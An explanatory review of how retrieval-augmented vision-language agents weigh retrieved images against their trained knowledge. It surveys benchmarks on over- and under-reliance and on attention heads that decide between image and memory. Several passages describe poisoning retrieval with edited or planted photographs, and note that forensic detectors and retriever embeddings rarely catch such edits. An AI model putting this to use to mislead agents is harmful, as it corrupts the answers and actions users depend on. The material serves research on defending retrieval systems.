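# How much a retrieval-augmented agent should trust retrieved images over its own knowledge

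## What does it mean for an agent to trust a retrieved image?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model fetches items from a collection or the web and answers with those items in its input. Early systems fetched text, but many now also fetch photographs, charts, scanned pages and screenshots, and pass them to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task over several steps, with tools such as a search engine. Retrieval supplies facts that the training data lacked or that have changed since training, and the gain can be large. *IRB* (2026), a text-only benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions drawn from 2025 Wikipedia articles. The model answered 30.4% correctly with no documents and 83.5% with retrieved ones. But a search can also return false information.

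Suppose someone asks an agent what colour the doors of a particular town hall are. Without searching, the model answers green. The agent then searches and finds a photograph that shows red doors. The council may have repainted them after the model's training ended, in which case red is right. Or the photograph may be twenty years old, show a different town hall, or come from somebody who wanted the agent to answer red. Trusting the image means basing the answer or action on it when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Neither always trusting retrieved images nor always dismissing them is a safe default, because some are misleading and others correct the model's mistakes.

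*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of edited images in RAG systems, tested models with a very similar question about the colour of the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup pub in Chester. The downspouts are red, but the edited photograph shows them as black.

### From the question to the answer

The user's question, or a search phrase that the agent writes from it, is the query. The collection has an index, which stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every image so that software can compare images with a query quickly. A retriever scores the indexed images against the query and returns the best *k* of them. The generator, here a vision-language model, takes the query together with those *k* images and writes the answer. In the notation of Liang and colleagues,

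$$Z_k = R(q, D), \qquad \hat{a} = M(q, Z_k)$$

where *q* is the query, *D* the collection, *R* the retriever, *Z_k* the images it returns, *M* the generator and *â* the answer. Their main experiments set *k* to 1, so a single photograph makes the whole case against the model's memory.

There are two usual ways to compute the score. In caption-based retrieval, a captioning model first writes a description *c* of each image *I*, and a text encoder *E_t* turns both the query and the description into vectors:

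$$S_{\text{caption}}(q, I) = \text{sim}(E_t(q), E_t(c))$$

Shared-embedding retrieval skips the description. An image encoder *E_v* maps the picture itself into the same space as the text, and its training has pulled pictures and matching sentences close together:

$$S_{\text{shared}}(q, I) = \text{sim}(E_t(q), E_v(I))$$

The function sim is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). Some systems, and the survey *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025), use the inner product *u·v* instead. The two give the same ranking when all vectors have length one.

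Current products offer both routes. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search recommends written descriptions for diagrams and flow charts, whose meaning lies in how the parts relate, and direct embedding for screenshots and product photos, where visual similarity matters. Some pipelines add a reranker, a slower and stronger model that re-scores the first batch of candidates. *MKG-RAG-Bench* (2026) lists rerankers as a separate class, alongside text-only retrievers. An agent may also search the web instead of an index of its own. The system in *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) sends its query to Google Image Search, takes the top ten results, discards broken and duplicate links, and keeps five.

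An automatic caption for the town hall might read "Victorian civic building with a clock tower", which matches the general subject but omits the doors. It may also omit the building's name, which the system often gets only from the text that arrives with the image (its caption, alt text, title, file name and page text).

### What the generator receives

Systems differ in how much of this they pass to the generator. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, the generator gets only the pixels, because the automatic caption is used just to find the image. In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) gave their generator the pixels, the image's title, its alt text or caption, its source page, and ordinary text passages. Other systems pass on a written summary instead of the image.

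Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared retrieval over text summaries of images with retrieval over the native images, using 40 questions about one company's earnings calls. Native images scored 13 points higher on mean average precision, which measures how near the top of the results the relevant items rank. They attribute the gap to information the summaries lose, such as layout and exact figures. But the two methods also used different embedding models, so that loss may not explain the whole gap.

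These choices change what "trusting the image" means. A generator that gets only a summary relies on another model's reading of the photograph, while one that gets only pixels has no date or source for it. A generator that gets both text and pixels may answer from the text alone. For example, if the alt text reads "town hall with its red doors", the model can answer "red" without using the picture. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) therefore separates questions that a caption can answer from questions that only the pixels can, and checks the second kind against the text that the retriever actually has. A test that skips this step may be measuring trust in captions rather than in images.

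### Memory against picture

Parametric knowledge, or the model's prior, is what the model can answer from its trained weights alone. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they use the closed-book answer, given with no retrieved evidence, as a stand-in. A single closed-book answer may be a lucky guess. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) asked the model each question five times and kept only those for which all five answers agreed. This keeps the experiment clean, but it also removes the questions on which the model's memory is unreliable, where a photograph should presumably matter most.

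A knowledge conflict occurs when retrieved evidence and parametric knowledge support different answers, such as when a model's weights favour "green" for the colour of a door and a retrieved photograph shows red. The literature also uses the term more broadly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) repeats a common taxonomy that includes contradictions between retrieved items and contradictions within training data. One question can involve more than one of these conflicts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) points out that facts that change over time are a likely source of inconsistent training data. Door colours change, so the training data may have contained both answers before any search.

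The names for the two possible errors come from research on people who take advice from AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by whether the person or the AI was right and whether the person switched to the AI's answer, which gives four outcomes. The same four outcomes apply when the model takes the person's place and the retrieved image takes the AI's.

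| | Model follows the image ("red") | Model keeps its closed-book answer ("green") |
|---|---|---|
| **Image right, memory wrong** (the doors are now red) | Correct update | Under-reliance |
| **Image wrong, memory right** (the doors are still green) | Over-reliance | Correct resistance |

If the doors are now blue, both sources are wrong and the grid does not apply. Each error rate also needs its own denominator. Over-reliance is a share of the cases in which memory was right and the image was wrong, and under-reliance is a share of the cases in which the image was right and memory was wrong. A model that always follows the image has an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of 100%, so either rate is of little use without the other. The terms also vary in the wider literature. *HealthContradict* (2025), a biomedical benchmark, uses "over-reliance on parametric knowledge"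 for cases in which a model keeps a wrong answer despite correct evidence, which is under-reliance in the table.

An agent that misreads a retrieved image needs better visual perception, whereas one that ignores the image has a problem of trust and needs to weight it differently. In *MRAG-Suite*, Ji (2025) checked 50 wrong answers by hand and found that in 40% of them the system had retrieved the right image but the model had misread or ignored it. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), who study retrieved text against images in *The Illusion of Grounding*, separate the two problems by measuring how far each source moves the model on its own before combining them. By that standard, a model does nothing wrong when it prefers a clear document to an image too blurred to make out.

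### Three roles for an image

Studies of "visual evidence" put images to quite different uses, and their results do not transfer freely from one use to another.

The town hall photograph is itself evidence, because it shows the answer without any text having to state it. *Visual-RAG* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 questions about plants, animals and fungi that call for this kind of evidence, such as what colour a particular species' stamens are. Only 5.35% of the images in the collection show the feature in question, so most pictures of the right species don't help.

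A picture can also be evidence because it contains writing, as a scan or a screenshot does. If the search had returned a scanned council notice saying "the doors will be painted red", the model would have to read it, and the notice would be only as reliable as its author. Lee and colleagues isolate this role by comparing a text passage rendered as an image with the same passage as plain text. When the passage contradicts a model's memory, several of their 13 models follow it more readily as an image than as text. Charts and slides fall somewhere between a photograph and a page of text.

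Other images only identify the subject of the question. A user might upload a photograph of the town hall and ask who designed it, while the evidence on the architect comes from a retrieved text. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested this with celebrities, buildings and artworks. Most of the models relied on memory more often when a picture introduced the subject than when its name did. This result doesn't contradict the previous paper's, although the headline findings may seem to conflict. The images in that paper carried the disputed claim, whereas these only identify the subject. The question of the doors belongs with *Visual-RAG*, and evidence from the other two roles bears on it only indirectly.

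### Four ways for the photograph to be wrong

| Fault | In the case of the doors | What it corrupts | Could the pixels alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | A true photograph from before a repainting | The link between the picture and the present | Only through dated details, such as cars or shop signs |
| Mislabelled | A true photograph of another town hall under this one's name | The link between the picture and its subject | Only by comparison with a known picture of the right building |
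| Edited | Somebody turned green doors red with software | The pixels | Yes in principle, if the edit left traces |
| Planted | Somebody put the picture where the agent would find it | The selection of what the agent sees | No |

The first three rows describe how a picture misleads, and "planted" describes how it got there, so the categories overlap. An attacker can plant an edited photograph, often called a poisoned image, or a genuine old one. The benchmark of Eletter and colleagues has seven families of image fault, and two of them leave the pixels unchanged, so forensic work on the file would not catch them. One puts a false caption on the original picture, and the other swaps in a picture from a different question.

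Even when an image's pixels have been changed, the traces may be too faint for current tools to detect. Liang and colleagues ran the forensic detector TruFor at its default threshold on 180 of their edited images, and it flagged 3.89%. The useful information for detecting stale or mislabelled images is outside the picture, in dates, captions, source pages, or signed credentials where they exist.

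The retriever does not do this checking, because both similarity formulas compare the content of a picture with the content of a query and have no term for date, source or truth. They measure relevance rather than reliability, written *r*, which is the probability that an image faithfully shows the present fact it is used to settle. A photograph of the town hall from 2006 and one from last week can have nearly the same score, and so can a picture and its edited copy. Liang and colleagues compared 180 such pairs in shared-embedding retrieval, and in 98.9% of them the two images lay within a cosine distance of 0.2 of each other.

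An image's rank is a weak guide even to whether it shows the relevant detail. When Wu and colleagues restricted each search to images of the correct species, the top result still showed the feature only 26% of the time. Ranking can also be biased. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that retrievers placed AI-generated images above real ones that were just as relevant. Retrievers don't rank images by trustworthiness, so an agent that takes the first result to be the most trustworthy is misinterpreting the order.

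### What changes when the system is an agent

An agent can look for more evidence, whereas a plain question-answering system gets one batch of images and must answer. The agent can open the page the photograph came from, look for a date, search for a second view of the doors, or ask the user. It can also abstain, which means either declining to answer or act, or asking for more evidence first.

This changes how one should score hesitation. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model since superseded, one image that contained the answer, it replied in 15.8% of cases that it could not decide, and the benchmark counted those replies as failures. An agent could reasonably treat the same reply as a reason to fetch another image, and the proprietary models in that study tended to do better with several images than with one. However, further checking takes time and helps only if the new evidence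 is independent, and five websites may all carry the same old photograph.

An agent can also act on its mistake. A person who reads "red" on a screen can still doubt it, but an agent with purchasing rights may already have ordered ten litres of red paint to touch up green doors. It may also have changed the building's entry in a public database, where later searches will find the error. Too much caution can also cause errors. If the doors are red and the agent continues to believe they are green, it will order the wrong paint.

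## Do models follow retrieved evidence when they already know the answer?

Models often follow retrieved evidence even when they already know the answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) is the best-known early measurement of this, though it used only text and tested models that companies have since replaced. It contains 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that gives the answer.

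The researchers altered the answer in copies of each document. They multiplied doses, records and figures from the news by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically (Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface). Six models answered the questions without a document and then with one, so when a model's own answer conflicted with the document, the researchers knew which was right.

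| Model | Follows a wrong document when its own answer was right | Keeps its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

The first column shows over-reliance and the second shows under-reliance. Every model over-relied on documents far more often than it under-relied on them. GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed correct documents about 90% of the time, so they differed in how well they resisted incorrect ones. The paper also reports lower "context bias" figures, such as 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the rates in the table, apparently because the denominator includes both kinds of case. Wu, Wu and Zou deliberately filled the set with errors and warn against treating any of these figures as rates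 for ordinary use.

Models were less likely to follow a document the larger its error was. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg. When the document was changed to say 45 mg, it answered 45, but when the document said 300 mg, it kept its original answer of 20. A photograph that shows red doors on a building whose doors are green contains a small error by comparison. Both colours are plausible, so the answer itself would give a model no reason to doubt the photograph.

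Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) of that answer. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the rate of following the document was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. The direction is sensible, but the effect is modest. Even in the subject with the largest effect, a model that was certain of its answer would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

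The prompt's wording and the number of documents also affected how closely models followed what they retrieved. GPT-4 followed documents less when the prompt invited it to use its judgment than when it demanded strict adherence. In a separate run, adding four more documents on similar subjects cut GPT-4o's over-reliance from 58.2% to 38.3%. The extra documents helped Claude Opus less and hurt it more. Its over-reliance fell from 28.7% to 23.7%, but its use of right documents fell from 90.1% to 77.8%.

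Wu, Wu and Zou also tried a correction that compares a model's confidence in its answers with and without the document. It ranks each confidence score relative to its usual level and keeps the answer that ranks higher. With this correction, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but its rate of wrongly keeping its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5% on the paper's halved scale.

Newer models behave much the same way. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek V4 on questions that all five could answer from memory. Each question came with a document that argued for a wrong answer. The models usually adopted that answer on every dataset except FaithEval, whose documents openly contradict common knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

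Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. In a second experiment, with realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. As in the olanzapine example, models are good at rejecting absurd claims, which a user would probably notice anyway.

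### The same passage as text and as an image

Lee and colleagues gave models conflicting passages from two datasets, presenting the same words as plain text and as an image. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote a separate passage supporting a different answer, while NQ-Swap uses a real passage with only the answer replaced.

The researchers tested each of their 13 models only on questions that it answered consistently from memory, so the set of questions differed between models. Of ConflictQA's 9,544 questions, 4,049 remained for GPT-4o and 1,198 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparisons between models are therefore less exact than comparisons between the two forms within one model.

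For each remaining question, the model saw a passage that contradicted its memory, either as text (*x_T*) or as a picture of that text in black letters on white (*x_I*). It answered three times. The external-source following rate (EFR) is the share of questions on which all three answers matched the passage:

$$\text{EFR}(x) = \frac{n(x)}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of questions kept for that model, and *n*(*x*) is the number on which it gave the passage's answer all three times when the passage came in form *x*. Lee and colleagues then compare the two forms with a normalised image-over-text gap:

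$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}$$

*F_I* is the model's following rate for images and *F_T* its following rate for text.

*G* is positive when a model follows the passages more often as images than as text, and negative when the reverse is true. If a model follows 45% of the passages as images and 30% as text, *G* is (45 − 30)/(45 + 30) × 100 = +20. A model that follows 6% as images and 4% as text also scores +20, although the difference is only 2 points. *G* therefore doesn't show how often a model follows the passages overall.

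On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +42.86 and GPT-5.4 scored +15.29. Most open models stayed within five points of zero, and the two LLaVA models, from an older open family, preferred text at −5.34 and −9.17. The paper also reports the plain differences, which can be used to calculate the rates behind *G*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed about 21% of the contradicting passages when they were given as text and 53% when the same words were shown as images. The smaller LLaVA model followed about 93% as text and 77% as images. So Claude, which had the strongest image preference in the study, still followed images less often than the smaller LLaVA model, which had the strongest text preference.

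The preference is not stable across datasets either. GPT-4o went from +9.75 on ConflictQA to −14.74 on NQ-Swap.

In a second experiment the model received two passages at once, one as text and one as an image. They supported different answers, and both contradicted a memory that was correct. The researchers also swapped the order. These are some of the gaps on ConflictQA:

| Model | One passage | Image first, then text | Text first, then image |
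|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.86 | +79.41 | +84.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.29 | +1.80 | +63.37 |
| GPT-4o | +9.75 | +4.40 | −19.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4.09 | −68.98 | +73.82 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.27 | −93.03 | +58.77 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.34 | −81.64 | −85.65 |

Eight of the 13 models reversed their preference when the order of the passages changed. Seven favoured whichever passage came last, and the eighth, GPT-4o, favoured whichever came first. For InternVL3-8B, the swap reversed the preference on two thirds of the individual questions. For such a model, the order of search results in a prompt can decide the answer, though the engineer who put them there may not have considered it.

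How systems prepare images before the model sees them may be part of the explanation. When Lee and colleagues resized and cropped images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, its gap on NQ-Swap went from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92. Preparing LLaVA's images the way Qwen2.5-VL does hardly changed LLaVA's results, so preparation cannot be the whole cause. Instructing models to consider both sources did not help consistently. It brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B closer to balance but pushed GPT-5.4's gap from +1.80 to +71.26 with the image first.

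### Pictures that contradict memory

All of this concerns pictures of text. *KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025), also known as SegSub, tested models on edited photographs. Software found the object each question was about and either removed it or changed its colour or shape. The researchers kept only the edited samples that passed an automatic quality check, about 35,000 of more than 200,000.

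They built three kinds of conflict, which are easy to translate to the town hall:

- The edit changes the answer, as when green doors become red. The right response is the new colour.
- Two photographs of the same thing disagree, because only one of them has been through the editor. The right response is that the question has no clear answer.
- The object is missing, as if somebody had replaced the doors with blank wall. Again the model should say that it cannot answer.

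On the first kind, models gave the original answer only about 20% of the time, which Carragher and colleagues interpret as resistance to relying on memory. But they did not first check that each model knew the original colour, so some of those photographs may not have contradicted its memory. Two people also inspected a sample of these edits and found that the new label matched the picture in 76% of cases, so some "original" answers may have been correct.

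Models did much worse on the other two kinds. No untrained model recognised more than 30% of the missing objects, and accuracy on conflicting photographs was below 1%. The models picked one of the two photographs, apparently at random, and ignored the other when answering.

The surroundings made the missing objects harder for ChatGPT to notice. The researchers removed the bat from a photograph of a child in a field and from one of a baseball player in a stadium. When asked what the child was holding, ChatGPT said nothing was clearly visible, but it described the player as holding a bat.

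Carragher and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on their edited pictures, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task. The models became much better at recognising missing objects. The tuned Qwen2 model also declined to answer 80% of the time when given unedited but irrelevant photographs from the WebQA dataset, up from 11% before tuning, so the models had not just learned to spot traces of the editing software.

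But the tuned models also began declining to answer when the two photographs agreed, and their accuracy on ordinary two-image questions collapsed. On recoloured objects, the training reduced original answers by four points for one model and had no effect on the other two.

In other experiments with edited pictures, models answered from memory far more often. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on a wider set of countable features. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 96.9% to 47.5%. The wrong answers clustered on the usual number, so poor counting alone cannot explain them.

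The difference from KOALA probably comes from the strength of the model's memory. Nearly every dog in the training data has four legs, but a particular horse or door could be almost any colour. *ClashEval* found the same pattern in text, where models were less likely to abandon answers they were more confident in. Counting thin legs is also harder than naming a colour, so memory has more opportunity to influence the answer. If this is right, the town hall resembles KOALA's recoloured objects more than the three-legged birds, and a model would usually report the colour it sees.

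### Is there a general bias towards text?

The claim that models trust words over pictures comes mainly from Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, who called it "blind faith in text". They gave ten models a picture, a question about it, and a short description that was accurate, wrong or irrelevant. They then took the cases in which the picture alone and the text alone led to different answers, and measured how often the model sided with the text:

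$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

The text preference ratio (TPR) is the share of answers that match the text rather than the image, excluding answers that match neither. When given wrong descriptions of everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a TPR of 85.5%, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. The TPR was 27.1% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for Claude Sonnet. The prompt warned all three models that the text might contain errors.

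"Blind faith" therefore describes some of these models much better than others. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) similarly found that when a picture and its caption didn't match, some models leaned towards the caption and others towards the picture, depending on the setting.

The two papers agree more than Lee and colleagues suggest when they present their results as contradicting the text bias. Both measures compare the same two shares, so TPR can be converted to *G* with the formula *G* = 100 × (1 − 2 × TPR). Claude Sonnet's TPR of 9.6% becomes a *G* of about +81, and Lee and colleagues found +79 and +85 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when text and image were both present. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's 85.5% becomes −71, and both LLaVA models in the later study scored below −80 on ConflictQA. The conversion is rough because the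 later study counts only answers that a model repeats three times, but much of the disagreement still comes from the two groups testing different models.

Another part comes from what the picture contains. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the text states an answer outright, while the model has to infer one from the photograph. A passage rendered as an image also states its answer, so it doesn't have that disadvantage.

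Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these influences. They gave four open models 2,765 conflicts between a passage and a picture, and made each source less reliable by degrees, blurring the picture or replacing words in the passage. Preferences shifted gradually towards whichever source was in better condition. A simple sum predicted them well:

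$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The score *s_J* is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the text's answer rather than the picture's. Its baseline, *π*₀, is the same log-odds with no evidence. *e_T* is how far the passage alone shifts the log-odds, and *e_V* is how far the picture alone does. The weights *β_T* and *β_V* show how much of each effect remains when the model has both. A ratio *β_T*/*β_V* above 1 is a bias towards text in the strict sense, because the model gives the passage more influence than the passage's strength alone would explain.

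With clean inputs, the passage was stronger evidence than the image for every model on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8, but the models often gave more weight to vision. On pictures of real-world scenes, the text evidence for Qwen3.5 was 2.88 times as strong as the visual evidence, and its weight ratio was about 0.675, which favours vision. The product of the two is 1.94, so the model still leaned towards the text. On scanned documents, the product was 0.95, close to even. Qwen3.5 favoured vision by nearly the same amount on both datasets, but a count of how often it sided with the text would suggest a text bias on the scenes and almost none on the documents.

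Barua and colleagues tested conflicts between two supplied sources but did not vary the model's memory independently, so they did not test whether a model follows retrieved evidence over what it already knows.

Studies also differ in what they set the evidence against. Deng and colleagues set a picture against a text. Lee and colleagues' one-passage test sets the evidence against the model's memory, with the same words in both conditions. In Paraselli and colleagues' experiment, the pictures only identify the subject, and a text always supplies the contradicting fact. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B kept its remembered answer in 2% of cases if the prompt named the building and in 83% if it showed a picture of it. Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to the extra time a model needs to recognise a pictured subject, which leaves its recall of stored facts active. The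 larger Gemma-3-27B showed almost no such gap.

The order of text and picture can also affect which one a model favours. Deng and colleagues found that placing text first increased text bias in Phi3.5, the only model they tested for this. In the later study, most of the models whose preference changed with the order instead favoured whatever came last. These results do not establish a general rule about order, and a study that uses only one order can mistake an effect of order for a preference between words and pictures.

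### When following is the right response

A following rate measures how often a model adopts what it retrieves, but it does not distinguish over-reliance from correct updating. If half the evidence is true and half is false, a model that follows 90% of the true evidence and 10% of the false evidence has the same overall rate, 50%, as a model that does the opposite.

In Lee and colleagues' one-passage test, the model always sees a passage that contradicts its remembered answer. The passage is false if the model remembered correctly, but if it remembered wrongly, the passage is true and a user would want the model to follow it. Claude's rise from 21% to 53% therefore combines new mistakes with new corrections, and the paper's main figures, which are averages, don't show how much of the rise comes from each.

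One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to resist misleading images and measured separately how often it followed false and true passages shown as images. Before training, it followed false passages 92.9% of the time and true ones 80.4% of the time, so it adopted errors more often than corrections. After training, the rates were 83.3% and 83.9%, so the model no longer favored errors but still followed false passages about as often as true ones.

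The mix of true and false evidence in a test can also reward a bad policy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested several methods on a version of *ClashEval* in which 89% of the documents were altered. With a Llama model, GenRead beat the paper's own system by ignoring the document and declining to answer 62% of the questions. On the unaltered documents, it scored 53.9 points lower than that system. An agent that behaved this way would do badly on a collection that was mostly accurate.

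Evidence can also be too weak to justify an update even when it is true. Suppose the town hall's doors are red, and the agent changes its answer from green to red after seeing a dark, blurred photograph of a building it cannot identify. This counts as a correct update in the four-way grid of errors, but the agent was lucky, and the same habit will mislead it when a blurred photograph shows the wrong building.

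## What inside a model decides whether the image or its memory wins?

Lee and colleagues measured how often 13 models answered from the image or from memory, but these rates don't show what inside a model determines the answer. If a model's weights are public, researchers can look for the parts of the calculation that push towards the image or memory, and change them to see whether the answer changes. Nearly all of this work uses open models of 72 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

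### Layers, heads and MLP blocks

A vision-language model turns its input into a sequence of tokens. Words become text tokens, and an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into image tokens. Each token is a vector that passes through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B). Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or small neural network), and each block adds its output to the vector. The vector at the last token determines the next word.

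An attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives the current token and every earlier one a weight, and the weights add up to one. The head's output is

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where *a_j* is the weight on token *j* and *v_j* is the information the head takes from it. If a head's weights on the image tokens add up to 0.6, it gives 60% of its attention to the image.

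An MLP block processes each token's vector separately. It can only transform what the vector already contains, using what it learned in training, and studies of text models have linked these blocks to stored facts. We would therefore expect the image to influence the answer through attention, and the model's memory to come largely from the MLP blocks.

Researchers use the logit lens to read a model's intermediate states. The model's last step multiplies the final vector by a matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier, to the output of a single block or head, to see which words score highest. The reading is approximate because the matrix was trained on final vectors. It also can't show whether a component affects the answer. To test that, researchers have to set the component's output to zero (ablation), block some of its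 attention (masking), or replace its output with one from another run (patching).

### When the picture contradicts memory

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces WHOOPS-AHA!, a dataset built from WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 pictures of implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote a sentence without its last word, such as "The wolf is howling at the", along with possible last words that fit common knowledge ("moon") and others that fit the picture ("sun").

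Without the picture of a wolf howling at the sun, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma3-12B gave it 100%. With the picture, those figures fell to 17% and 0.02%, and "sun" became more likely, at 26% and 44%. The researchers removed cases in which the model scored the pictured word higher even without the picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3. Once the models saw the pictures, the remembered word outscored the pictured one in only 27% and 24% of these cases. The paper calls this share "factual accuracy", but a low figure means that the models usually followed the image. That isn't necessarily an error, since "sun" is the correct word for the wolf picture.

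The logit lens showed roughly the expected split between attention and MLP blocks. Attention blocks tended to favour the picture's word, increasingly so from about layer 15 of LLaVA-NeXT, while MLP blocks often favoured the remembered word, most strongly in the last layer. Only a few attention heads consistently favoured one of the two words. From the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT, Ortu and colleagues selected the 20 that most favoured the picture's word and the 20 that most favoured the remembered word. The image-favouring heads gave about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with just under 30% for the memory-favouring heads and 22% for the average head.

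They then changed the attention weights of both groups at the last token:

$$A_{\text{img}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{img}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}}$$

The first rule applies to the image-favouring heads and the second to the memory-favouring heads. When *λ* is 1, the image-favouring heads receive nothing from the image, and the memory-favouring heads put twice as much weight on the text. When *λ* is 3, the factor for the image is −2, so the image-favouring heads subtract the image's information from the answer. Negative values of *λ* strengthen the image's influence instead.

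Varying *λ* between −3 and 3 moved factual accuracy in LLaVA-NeXT from 27% to as low as 16% and as high as 74%. In Gemma3, accuracy rose to 83% from a baseline that the paper gives as 18% in one place and 24% in another. However, these figures show only which of two words ranked higher. At *λ* = 3, the remembered word's average rank in LLaVA-NeXT's whole vocabulary dropped from 3rd to 31st, so "moon" could beat "sun" even if the model would produce neither. Stronger interventions usually made the model's captions ungrammatical.

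Several checks suggest that the selected heads matter. Making the same change to 100 random heads had little effect, as did intervening on the last three MLP blocks. On a test of whether objects appear in ordinary pictures, removing the image from the image-favouring heads left accuracy unchanged, at 84% for Gemma3 and 87% for LLaVA-NeXT. Without any picture, both models scored at the chance level of 50%. The heads therefore seem to matter more for conflicts between image and memory than for processing images in general. When the researchers repeated the search on recoloured photographs of everyday objects, 13 of the 20 image-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the 20 in Gemma3 were the same as before.

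In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked five models about similar recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is, the models' accuracy fell from 92–96% with a normal picture to 18–56% with the blue one. The models relied too heavily on an image that was irrelevant to the question.

Only 2.5–4.8% of heads strongly affected whether the model answered from the picture or from memory. Ablating the heads that supported the switch to memory changed 68–96% of the correct answers to "usually" questions, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers to questions about the colour in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report what they see by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. The two kinds of question were worded differently, so some of those heads may just respond to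 the word "usually". When the researchers selected heads by changing the picture instead of the question, ablation changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture, so the difference in how ablation affects the two kinds of answer may be smaller than the main result suggests.

The default can also fail in the other direction, as when models count two legs on a three-legged bird. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) traced such cases across ten model architectures and found that many are consistent with the model encoding the visual information but a strong prior overriding it.

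Findings about individual heads need some caution. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) chose sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways and used each set to steer the model towards one picture in a grid. No set steered better than random sets from the same layers. Random sets also varied so much that a single one is a poor baseline. Masking separated the chosen heads from random ones much better. Their task involved no conflict with memory, so their results don't refute the wolf experiment. But Ortu and colleagues chose their control heads at random, while the heads they tested cluster in the last layers, so random heads from those layers would have been a stricter comparison.

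### When the picture only identifies the subject

Paraselli and colleagues use text to contradict what the model knows. They begin the prompt with a false statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then either name the tower or show a photograph of it, and ask where it is.

They built 37,970 such pairs, but kept a pair for a given model only if that model could name the subject from the photograph and recall the true fact. This left between about 1,100 and 2,600 pairs per model. For questions about who made an artwork, the models answered from memory at these rates:

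| Model | Artwork named | Artwork shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.6% | 37.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1% | 6.7% |
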